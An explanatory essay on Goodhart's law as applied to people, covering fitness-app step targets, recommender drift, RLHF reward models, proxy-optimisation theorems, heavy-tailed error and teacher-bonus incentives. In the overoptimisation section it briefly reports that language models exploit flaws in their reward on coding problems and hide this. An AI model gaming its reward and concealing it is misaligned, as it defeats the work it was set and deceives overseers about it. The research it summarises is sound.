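# Goodhart's law applied to people: what happens when a person's welfare or behaviour is optimised

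## What it means to optimise a person

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines work to raise the measure. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who proposed it in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy. Later writers have applied it to exam results, crime statistics, hospital targets and machine learning. Often the measure describes a person, as with a credit score, a step count, a mood rating or the mark someone gives a chatbot's answer. This complicates the law because people, unlike a money supply, can notice the measurement and react to it, and their wishes can change along the way. Philosophers also dispute whether a person has any single goal that a measure could stand for.

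Suppose a company builds a fitness app to raise each user's daily step count. Steps are easy to record, and people who walk more are generally healthier, so the step count serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, which here is the user's health. The proxy becomes a target once the software or the user starts working to raise it. From then on, some ways of adding steps will not improve the user's health, such as pacing on a sprained ankle.

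*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the research app HeartSteps for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, a learning algorithm either sends the user a suggestion to be active or sends nothing. Its target is the step count over the following 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The target does not include blood pressure, and the wristband that counts steps also picks up stray hand movements.

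How far such a target diverges from health depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a process searches for ways to raise the target. HeartSteps applies little pressure because it has only two options at each decision and makes a few hundred decisions per user. Software that could write any message, send it at any hour, and add streaks or cash prizes would search much more widely. It would be more likely to find something that raises the recorded step count without improving anyone's health.

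In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) state the same ideas formally. A goal G assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The optimiser doesn't know enough to act on G, so they act on a proxy M, for instance by accepting only states in which M reaches some threshold c. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. Random error in the proxy is enough to weaken that relationship even if nobody cheats, but the goal itself gets worse only under narrower conditions.

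### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns looked most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. The oil shock and high inflation could explain some of the trouble, but not why it looked worst for the chosen aggregates. At a conference in Sydney he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on only limited observations. Goodhart also wrote the entry on the law in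 the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, *Goodhart's law* (2025).

In the monetary version of Goodhart's law, financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes from a 1990 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, and money then moves out of the category that the central bank is counting. Goodhart adds that once the authorities have announced a target, they have a reason to show that they met it and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so.

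According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. Campbell studied how governments evaluate social programmes, and in the 1970s he proposed what he called pessimistic laws. He argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on the children's gains in test scores, and they taught the children the answers to specific items on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the children knew, and the teaching got worse.

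Campbell also compared Chicago's voting returns with its census. People there distrusted the returns, which had elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The trouble in Chicago came more from what people did with a figure than from the counting. This suggests that McIntyre's analogy between Goodhart's law and the uncertainty principle in physics, which he draws because measuring a system usually disturbs it, is loose.

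The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities. She was restating a line written the year before by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. In her example, the more everyone expects good examination results, the less well those results distinguish one candidate from another.

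These are different claims. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities and leaves open whether anyone ends up worse off. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and only his includes damage to the underlying activity. Strathern's drops the "tend to" and says the measure fails outright. That is too strong as a general rule, because a target can lose some of its accuracy and remain useful. A user of the fitness app may walk more and become healthier while the step count becomes a poorer guide to their health. Goodhart's wording covers this case, but Campbell's second law does not, because nothing has gone wrong with the walking. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that later writers have extended the original idea so far that the term may now be ambiguous.

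### Three positions a person can occupy

Radix UK's *Big data*, an article based partly on an interview with Goodhart, treats the law as a statement about how people behave. That fits the teachers and the banks, but it fits less well when a person is measured and does nothing to influence the result, so it helps to ask what part the person plays.

A person may be pursuing a target that others have set. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses one such case, in which a statistician publishes a formula for predicting outcomes, much like those lenders use to allocate consumer credit. The people being scored then change the facts that go into the formula, as long as the gain in their score is worth the effort or expense. A fitness app that displays a goal of 10,000 steps puts its user in the same position, with lower stakes. Such goals can fail even when nobody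 games them. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) points to growing evidence that fixed goals discourage some people, who then walk no more than before or even less. Some apps let users choose their own goals, and *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) sets out to compare these with goals that an algorithm generates.

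In HeartSteps, by contrast, the target is the person's own behaviour, which the algorithm optimises by choosing when to send a prompt. The user does not need to know which number the algorithm is designed to raise, or even that it is optimising one.

A person's verdict can also be the target. Consider a recommender system, software that chooses what to show someone next, which asks its user after each item whether they would like more or less of some quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a paper from 2024, works through a toy version. Each item is a number x, and the user is most satisfied by items close to a fixed inner preference θ. The user's answers, however, depend on a biased preference that past items have pulled towards themselves:

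θₜ = (αθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (α + t)

Here α sets how much weight the inner preference keeps. If θ = 0, α = 10 and the first ten items all have the value 1, the biased preference is 10/20, or 0.5. A user with this preference who is shown an item of 0.3 will ask for more, although an item nearer 0 would satisfy them better. The user answers sincerely, but a system that follows those answers still moves away from what satisfies them.

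One system can put the same person in all three positions. An app might display a daily goal, time its prompts to raise the user's steps, and ask each evening how motivated the user feels, then use the answer to shape the next day's prompts. Recent designs for HeartSteps have some of these features. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the target is the user's commitment to being active that day, and the step count is only an intermediate link. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) simulates a version in which the app can send a survey that is assumed to reveal this commitment. A real user might answer out of politeness, or give whatever answer seems most likely to stop the surveys.

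When a measure fails, the cause depends on which of these positions the person is in. An applicant with an inflated credit score had a motive to inflate it. A HeartSteps user whose wristband counts stirring a saucepan as steps had no such motive, so rules against cheating would not help. The recommender's user is also honest, but the measure fails because it relies on answers that the system has influenced.

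### Welfare and behaviour

Targets also differ in whether they describe a person's welfare or behaviour. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Behaviour is what the person does, and many targets measure it partly because it is far easier to record.

Optimising a person's behaviour can conflict with optimising her welfare. For example, a HeartSteps user might spend the hour after dinner with her teenage son, the only hour of the day they share. If a prompt arrives and she goes for a walk, the app might record 2,000 extra steps. The evening would be a success by the app's target, but her life may have gone slightly worse, even allowing for some benefit to her heart. Her choice to go shows that she preferred the walk only if behaviour is proof of what a person wants, which is disputed.

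Liao and colleagues knew that frequent prompts become a burden, so their algorithm keeps a running "dosage" score. At each decision time it multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received a prompt since the last one. A single prompt therefore keeps about 77% of its weight after a day and about 17% after a week. The algorithm uses this score to estimate how much another prompt now would reduce later step counts, and sends nothing when the expected loss is too large. Annoyance therefore counts against a prompt only to the extent that it makes people walk less, and doesn't count at all if a user resents every message but walks just as much.

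The app sends nothing when sensors indicate that the user might be driving. The designers imposed this protection as a separate rule because a step count does not measure the danger of reading a message at the wheel.

Optimising welfare directly would avoid some of this, but no sensor measures welfare, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Commitment, the newer target, is a state of mind and perhaps closer to welfare, but a person can be deeply committed to exercise while injured or unhappy.

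### Rewards and reward models

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that matters most here. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning program, called an agent, that observes the current state at each decision time, selects an action and receives a reward, a single number for which higher is better. The rule that links states to actions is called a policy, and training adjusts it to maximise the total expected reward. In HeartSteps, the state includes the user's location, the temperature and yesterday's step count, the action is to send a suggestion or not, and the reward is the logarithm of the next half hour's steps. The program tries both actions and gradually chooses more often whichever has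 led to more reward in similar circumstances.

Designers also decide how far ahead the program should look. A common method multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which is ten decisions, or two days of HeartSteps prompts, when γ = 0.9. Only the next half hour counts when γ = 0. A longer horizon lets the program account for users who tire of the prompts and stop responding, but it still maximises steps.

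Designers choose the reward. Gazi and colleagues list step count, the user's feelings about physical activity, and engagement (recorded use of the app) as possible rewards for HeartSteps. The same algorithm would learn a different policy from each, and if the reward were engagement, it would come to favour whatever gets people to open the app. The HeartSteps team has changed the reward between versions, and Gazi and colleagues stress that such changes require human oversight.

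Helpfulness, like many goals, cannot be measured directly or defined by a formula, so chatbot developers estimate it from human judgements. Raters typically see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would prefer. In the usual version, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is a proxy for raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the answer.

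*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a system can produce three answers to a question. Each answer has a true acceptability and a spurious appeal, which is some feature that the reward model scores as if it were quality. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious appeal.

| Answer | How often the system produces it | True acceptability | Spurious appeal | Reward |
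|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model gives its highest reward to C, the worst answer, but C rarely appears in the system's ordinary output. A beats B on both reward and acceptability, so the two rise together across that output, and anyone who checked a sample of it would have reason to trust the reward model. The harm depends on the optimisation pressure. If the system draws two answers at random and keeps the one with the higher reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.81. If it keeps the highest-reward answer from a hundred draws, the average falls to about 0.47, because a hundred draws will usually include C.

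## When raising a partial measure makes things worse

Optimisation pressure made the difference in the example of the three chatbot answers, but the harm a target does also depends on how the proxy differs from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimisation can break the link between the two: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant introduced them in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

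### Four mechanisms

Suppose a woman rates her mood every evening for a year and then looks up her highest-rated evening to learn what makes her happy. Each rating equals her real mood plus some random error. For example, she may have filled in the form just after a glass of wine. Her highest-rated evening probably had both a good mood and an error that raised the rating. If mood and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an evening that scored 4 points above her average was really about 2 points better. This is regressional Goodhart, and it affects every measure that is not exact. It is the mildest of the four types, because the top-rated evening is still her best guess at her happiest one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means moving extreme ratings towards the average.

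*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is only the irreducible error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. The objection seems right for measures of people. They all contain error, so if error alone were enough for the law to apply, it would apply to every one of them and give no reason to distrust any in particular.

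In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the human taste for sugar as an example. Our ancestors rarely found much sugar, and for them sweetness was a fair guide to nutrition. A person who follows the same taste in a supermarket can eat far more sugar than any ancestor did, and becomes less healthy. Sometimes the relationship was always curved but looked straight over the range people had observed. In other cases it changes past a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Either way, the relationship can fail suddenly, which makes the failure harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

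Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. People who have had no bad news from a doctor are probably healthier than people who have, so a man might avoid doctors in order to stay healthy, which would spare him the news but not prevent illness. Garrabrant, who offers this example, isn't sure that anyone really avoids doctors for this reason. The mistake comes from intervening on the proxy, and it does not arise when the proxy is used only to select people. Choosing people with clean check-ups from a crowd would still produce a healthier group than average.

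Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Suppose a man tries five meditation apps and keeps the one he gives the highest mood ratings. A developer who knows how he chooses and wants his subscription can make the app ask for a rating right after its most soothing track. His ratings then reflect the timing of the question more than the value of the app. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where whoever sets the measure creates the conflicting motive by paying for results. They call these cobra effects, after a story that British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

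The mechanisms often occur together, and none of them determines how much damage follows. Working that out requires a model of what a person loses while the measure goes up.

### An incomplete measure and a limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had in mind a human giving a robot a goal, but the model is abstract enough to describe one person's life.

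In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. For a person, the list might include mood, friendship, health and savings. True utility, which represents the true objective, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so there is also a cost function that rises with every attribute, and only states with a cost of zero or less are feasible. Each attribute has a lower bound.

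The proxy increases when any attribute it includes increases, but it leaves out at least one of the L attributes. An optimiser then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path it takes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. Suppose the proxy includes mood but not friendship, and friendship is still above its lower bound in the final state. Reducing friendship a little would free some resources without lowering the proxy. Spending them on mood would raise the proxy, so the state was not final. The same argument works for each missing attribute, however much the person cares about it, because the proof does not use true utility.

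The gains in the measured attributes may be worth more than the losses, so this does not yet prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality of engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 for each measured attribute and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total can climb to 20, with all four attributes at 5. The total then falls to 14.1, with the measured attributes at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and report an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers could have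 chosen.

### Mood and friendship

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), reduces the model to two features. His are happiness and beauty, but mood and friendship serve equally well. Let x be a woman's mood, which an app measures, and y her friendships, which it does not. The feasible states are those with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

and the true value of her life is x + y. Each further unit of either feature costs twice as much as the unit before. The best she can do is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. An app that maximises mood alone ends near (4.25, 0), worth 4.25.

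Suppose she starts at (3, 3), and the app uses up her spare resources before it cuts into her friendships. Her life then passes through these points:

| Mood (x) | Friendship (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The app does some good at first, and at (4, 2) she is still no worse off than when she started. Almost all the harm comes from the last quarter-unit gain in mood, which comes with a loss of two units of friendship. If she starts at (2, 2) instead, where her life is worth 4, the same policy leaves her slightly better off, at 4.25. She would have gained much more if the app had stopped at (4, 2), where her life was worth 6.

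Neth measures the damage in two ways. The ideal proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the best feasible one. Here it is about 2.4 wherever she starts, so it would be worth giving up any smaller amount of value to find out about her friendships and maximise the true value instead. The actual proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

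### Compactness and its replacements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. Compactness requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes, is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must either violate the cost constraint or lead to a bad state. Diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to guarantee this, given a few technical assumptions. When Compactness holds, true utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower bound.

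Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about lower bounds. The mood example satisfies Compactness, but the woman who starts at (2, 2) gains because her friendships cannot fall below zero. If they could fall to −10, maximising mood would take her to about (4.32, −10), worth −5.68. The theorem therefore shows that optimising the proxy would be ruinous if things could get bad enough, but it doesn't show whether they can.

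He also objects that Compactness excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If there is a worst level, every feasible state is at least that good, and without the lower bounds the feasible states extend forever toward smaller amounts. Neth's example passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of lives and the slide into the corner stay the same, but Compactness no longer holds. This objection has some force for a single person, since a finite life with a finite capacity for suffering may well have a worst level.

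Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best feasible state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy drives all the missing features to their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it never reaches a best state. The best life in the example has 3.32 units of friendship, so the example satisfies the condition, but maximising mood may still be better than doing nothing.

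Actual Balance requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with this feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy will eventually leave the person worse off than when she started. The condition holds at (3, 3), because her life there is worth 6 and no friendless life is worth more than 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where her life is worth only 4.

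These conditions are also easier to accept for anyone who doubts that a person has an exact true objective. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of possible lives, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only that some lives are best.

### Balance in a single life

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed resource. A good settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. The condition seems plausible for a single life even without the analogy. A measure of mood leaves out friendship, knowledge, competence and much else, and Minimal Balance fails only if the best possible life would contain as little as possible of all of them. Someone who thinks that only mood matters might accept that, but then mood is not a partial measure for them. The condition is more likely to fail for a broad measure that omits something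 minor, such as neat handwriting.

Actual Balance is less secure because it depends on how the person's life is going now. A woman with close friends and an ordinary mood satisfies it if no improvement in mood could make up for losing all her friends. Someone who is severely depressed and has already lost touch with almost everyone may be closer to (2, 2), and a program that raised only her mood could leave her better off. Neth appeals to the idea that things are usually the way they are for some reason, so one shouldn't change them radically without measuring everything that matters. This is only moderately convincing for individuals, because although habits built up over years often protect things that nobody measures, people also get stuck in lives that suit them badly.

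Even if both conditions hold, the first theorem may not apply to a real life, because it assumes that every reduction in friendship frees resources for mood. Friends also make people happier, so an app that cut its user off from all of them would make her mood harder to raise. A powerful optimiser would then keep as much friendship as it needed to raise her mood and sacrifice only the rest. For example, the woman might stop visiting a dying friend because the visits make her sad, even though she would not want to have missed them.

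The theorem also assumes that the proxy can always rise a little further if resources are available, but a mood rating cannot go above 10. It also assumes that the optimiser has enough control to reach the corner. HeartSteps has far less control than that, because it can only send a suggestion or send nothing. Neth acknowledges that a lack of control can prevent the failure.

His results describe where optimisation ends up but don't estimate how fast it gets there. He quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to hope we die before seeing a proxy fail. But a person using a single app could delete it, or die, before the proxy fails.

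### Measures that include everything

Adding friendship to the measure may not be enough if the measure gives it the wrong weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute the person cares about but trade the attributes off at different rates than the person would. Optimising such a proxy leads to a point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind is guaranteed to push true value down to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a point where true value is that low. In their example, an AI restaurant manager trained to care about meals served and customer satisfaction sacrifices satisfaction completely.

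In the mood example, the frontier runs from (4.25, 0) to (0, 4.25), so the worst outcome of this kind is worth 4.25. But the theorem shows only that a bad proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues say clearly that they have not shown this to be likely. If the app maximised a weighted sum, it would give up friendship altogether only if it counted mood at least 19 times as heavily. With a weight of three to one, it would end at about (3.91, 2.32), which is worth 6.23. That is better than the start at (3, 3) and close to the best possible 6.64. A crude measure of friendship may therefore be much better than none.

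Cross and colleagues also consider a test that compares the proxy with true value across a continuous range of states. If the test allows any error, however small, some proxy can pass it and still peak at the worst state, on a spike too narrow for the test to catch. Answer C, which the chatbot rarely produced, was such a spike. Cross and colleagues admit that the proxy in their proof is unnatural.

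A measure can also fail by rewarding the steps that lead to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a toy process in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step, or move on to the terminal goal, which is what matters. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward but then commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there forever. An app that gave points both for planning an evening with friends and for the evening itself could have the same problem if its user earned the most points by only planning.

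### Thin and heavy tails

Another approach treats the gap between measure and goal statistically, without asking which features are missing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and ask what happens to G as one selects ever higher values of M. The answer depends largely on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values. Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve and much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth.

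Viewing time is a partial measure of how much a man enjoys an evening of television. If he watched for two hours, he probably liked the programme, but eleven hours is more likely to be a result of insomnia than of extraordinary enjoyment. His enjoyment has a limit, but the error in the measure can grow beyond it, so selecting for the longest evenings eventually selects for error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results for several such cases, at first assuming that the error is independent of the goal. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, tighter selection first raises the average goal, then sharply lowers it to about what random choice would give. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed error is to select no more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9,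 the limit is roughly the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which any mood questionnaire is unlikely to reach.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the measure rises without limit.

| Outcome | What happens under strong optimisation |
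|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome occurs when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The average value of G then grows in proportion to M, by a factor of

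(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, each further unit of the measure brings 0.8 units of the goal. Meanwhile the correlation between the two, among the options still in the running, shrinks towards zero. The fitness app user who becomes healthier while her step count becomes a poorer guide to her health is in this position.

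For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal to zero, and oddly, a lighter tail makes it fall faster. In the television case, this would mean that the man watches longest on the nights he is most miserable, so maximising his viewing time would select for misery. A single constructed example does not show how common such cases are, but it does show that the outcome depends on whether the largest errors coincide with the worst states, as well as on the tails.

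El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of the recommender whose user drifts towards past items gives some idea of how large the effect can be. They generated 100,000 versions of the algorithm and gave each two scores for the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The true score used the user's actual resistance to influence (α = 5), while the designers' score assumed he was much harder to influence (α = 50). Across all versions, the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest designers' score got 61,099 on that score but only 986 on the true score, while another version had a true score of 56,539.

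Researchers disagree somewhat about which outcome to expect by default. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Its argument is largely that the favourable outcomes need narrow conditions, and that there is no particular reason to expect the gap between intention and training to meet them. Majka and El-Mhamdi are more cautious and call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

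Whether raising a partial measure of a person makes things worse depends partly on the measure. A mood rating from 1 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 9 points, so its errors can't have a heavy tail, whereas hours watched or money spent can differ much more from what they are supposed to indicate. But a bounded scale doesn't guarantee a good result, since someone in a manic episode might rate her mood 10 every day.

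### When the proxy understates the benefit

Some proxies understate the benefit of optimising them. Stuart Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* starts from a proxy U and a true goal V that agree in ordinary circumstances, and defines a second goal, V′ = 2U − V. If maximising U raises it to 10 while V falls to 4, V′ rises to 16, so the proxy understated the benefit for anyone whose goal was V′. Since V can equally be defined in terms of V′, there is no mathematical reason to favour either goal. Any belief that optimising a proxy for human values will turn out badly must therefore rest on something particular about those values or the world.

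One reply in the discussion is that a proxy chosen only because it matched the goal in the past will almost certainly not match it near the optimum. This explains why the proxy stops being a guide to the goal, but not why the goal would fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model offers a better explanation, which is that resources are limited, so raising a measure usually takes time, money or attention away from something else. Unmeasured features can also benefit, and the measure then misses those gains. A physiotherapist might set a patient the target of walking 500 metres, and once the patient can walk to the shops again, he may also see his neighbours and sleep better. The same target could become harmful later if he gave up seeing his neighbours to fit in more walking.

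### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known experiments on this pattern are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised language models against a reward model and tracked a separate "gold" score, which stood in for the judgement of human raters. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. They also related their setting to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. For example, longer answers might score well because informative answers tend to be long, and a system that learned this would write longer answers that were no better. They did not expect adversarial effects from their models, which were not capable enough, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Neth cites more recent evidence that language models exploit flaws in their reward on coding problems and hide this.

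Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the initial rise geometrically. They treat the proxy and the true reward as two directions in a space of possible behaviours. Far from any constraint, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. In the mood example the angle is 45 degrees, and the woman who starts at (3, 3) gains until the budget runs out. After that, the app can raise her mood only by moving along the edge of the feasible region, and soon each step reduces her friendship more than it raises her mood.

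Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to a result that Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise, this can fail when the reward has heavy tails, because there is always some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a small penalty but a low true reward.

Gao and colleagues could see when the gold score began to fall because they measured it alongside the proxy. A mood-tracking app has no separate measure of how well its user's life is going, and she may notice the loss of a friendship only months after the app began to crowd it out. Neth suggests stopping optimisation once things get worse, but this works only if someone notices in time.

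## How people behave when they are judged by a measure

In most of the examples so far, software did the optimising, but when an employer or a government judges people by a measure, the people optimise it themselves, and they often know where it falls short. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a school, pays an agent, such as a teacher, whose effort it can only partly observe.

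### Dividing effort between two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer has a good measure of output. Earlier models usually treated work as a single quantity, so the main drawback of a bonus was that it made the worker's income less certain. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead gave the worker several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Standardised tests can measure basic skills, but they largely miss the curiosity and creative thinking that teachers also encourage.

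In the model, the teacher receives a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with the measured result. She divides her effort to maximise her expected pay, minus deductions for the burden of the work and for risk. If the two tasks compete for her time and energy, a bonus for one reduces her effort on the other.

Suppose a teacher who gets no bonus spends four hours a week preparing lessons on tested skills and four on untested ones, because she likes to do the job properly. A bonus for test results makes her work longer, but for every two hours she adds to the tested skills, she cuts one from the untested ones.

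| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value to pupils if every hour is worth 1 | Value if an untested hour is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Large | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Test results improve with each increase in the bonus. But the pupils are worse off with each increase, as the last column shows, even though the teacher's working hours rise from 8 to 12.

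Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus per unit of tested effort, which can be written as

b = (v₁ − s·v₂) / (1 + R)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of another hour on the tested and untested skills, and s is the number of untested hours that each extra tested hour displaces. R grows with the random error in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk. In the example s is 0.5. If the test has no random error, R is zero, and the best bonus is 0.5 when all hours are worth 1. When an untested hour is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school should pay her less for better results. A teacher can easily make results worse, so in practice the school would do best to offer no bonus. The test can therefore be perfectly accurate about the skills it covers and still be a bad basis for pay.

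Work on one task can also make the other easier. If preparing pupils for a reading test makes it easier to hold a good discussion with them, s is negative and the best bonus is higher than if neither task affected the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach their strongest conclusion for a worker who is equally willing to spend an hour on either of two tasks. If only one task earns a bonus, she drops the other completely. For example, if a homeowner pays a builder extra for finishing on time, the builder might stop taking care over details, which is harder to measure. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract of this kind is a fixed fee, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

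This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that workers may enjoy their work up to a point. Weak incentives would be a poor choice for someone who worked only when paid by results. Another solution is to split the job, so that one teacher is paid by results to teach the tested skills and a colleague on a fixed wage teaches the rest.

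### Moving effort to what is counted

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence of how people fill a quota. It studied a Chinese medical-device company that opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required every employee to submit 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they fell short, and repeat offenders faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

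By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, so the quota partly worked. But among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Gong and colleagues read the text of the queries and found that 31% of them either repeated, word for word, one the employee had already submitted that month or had nothing to do with work. Use more than doubled in the last working days of the month.

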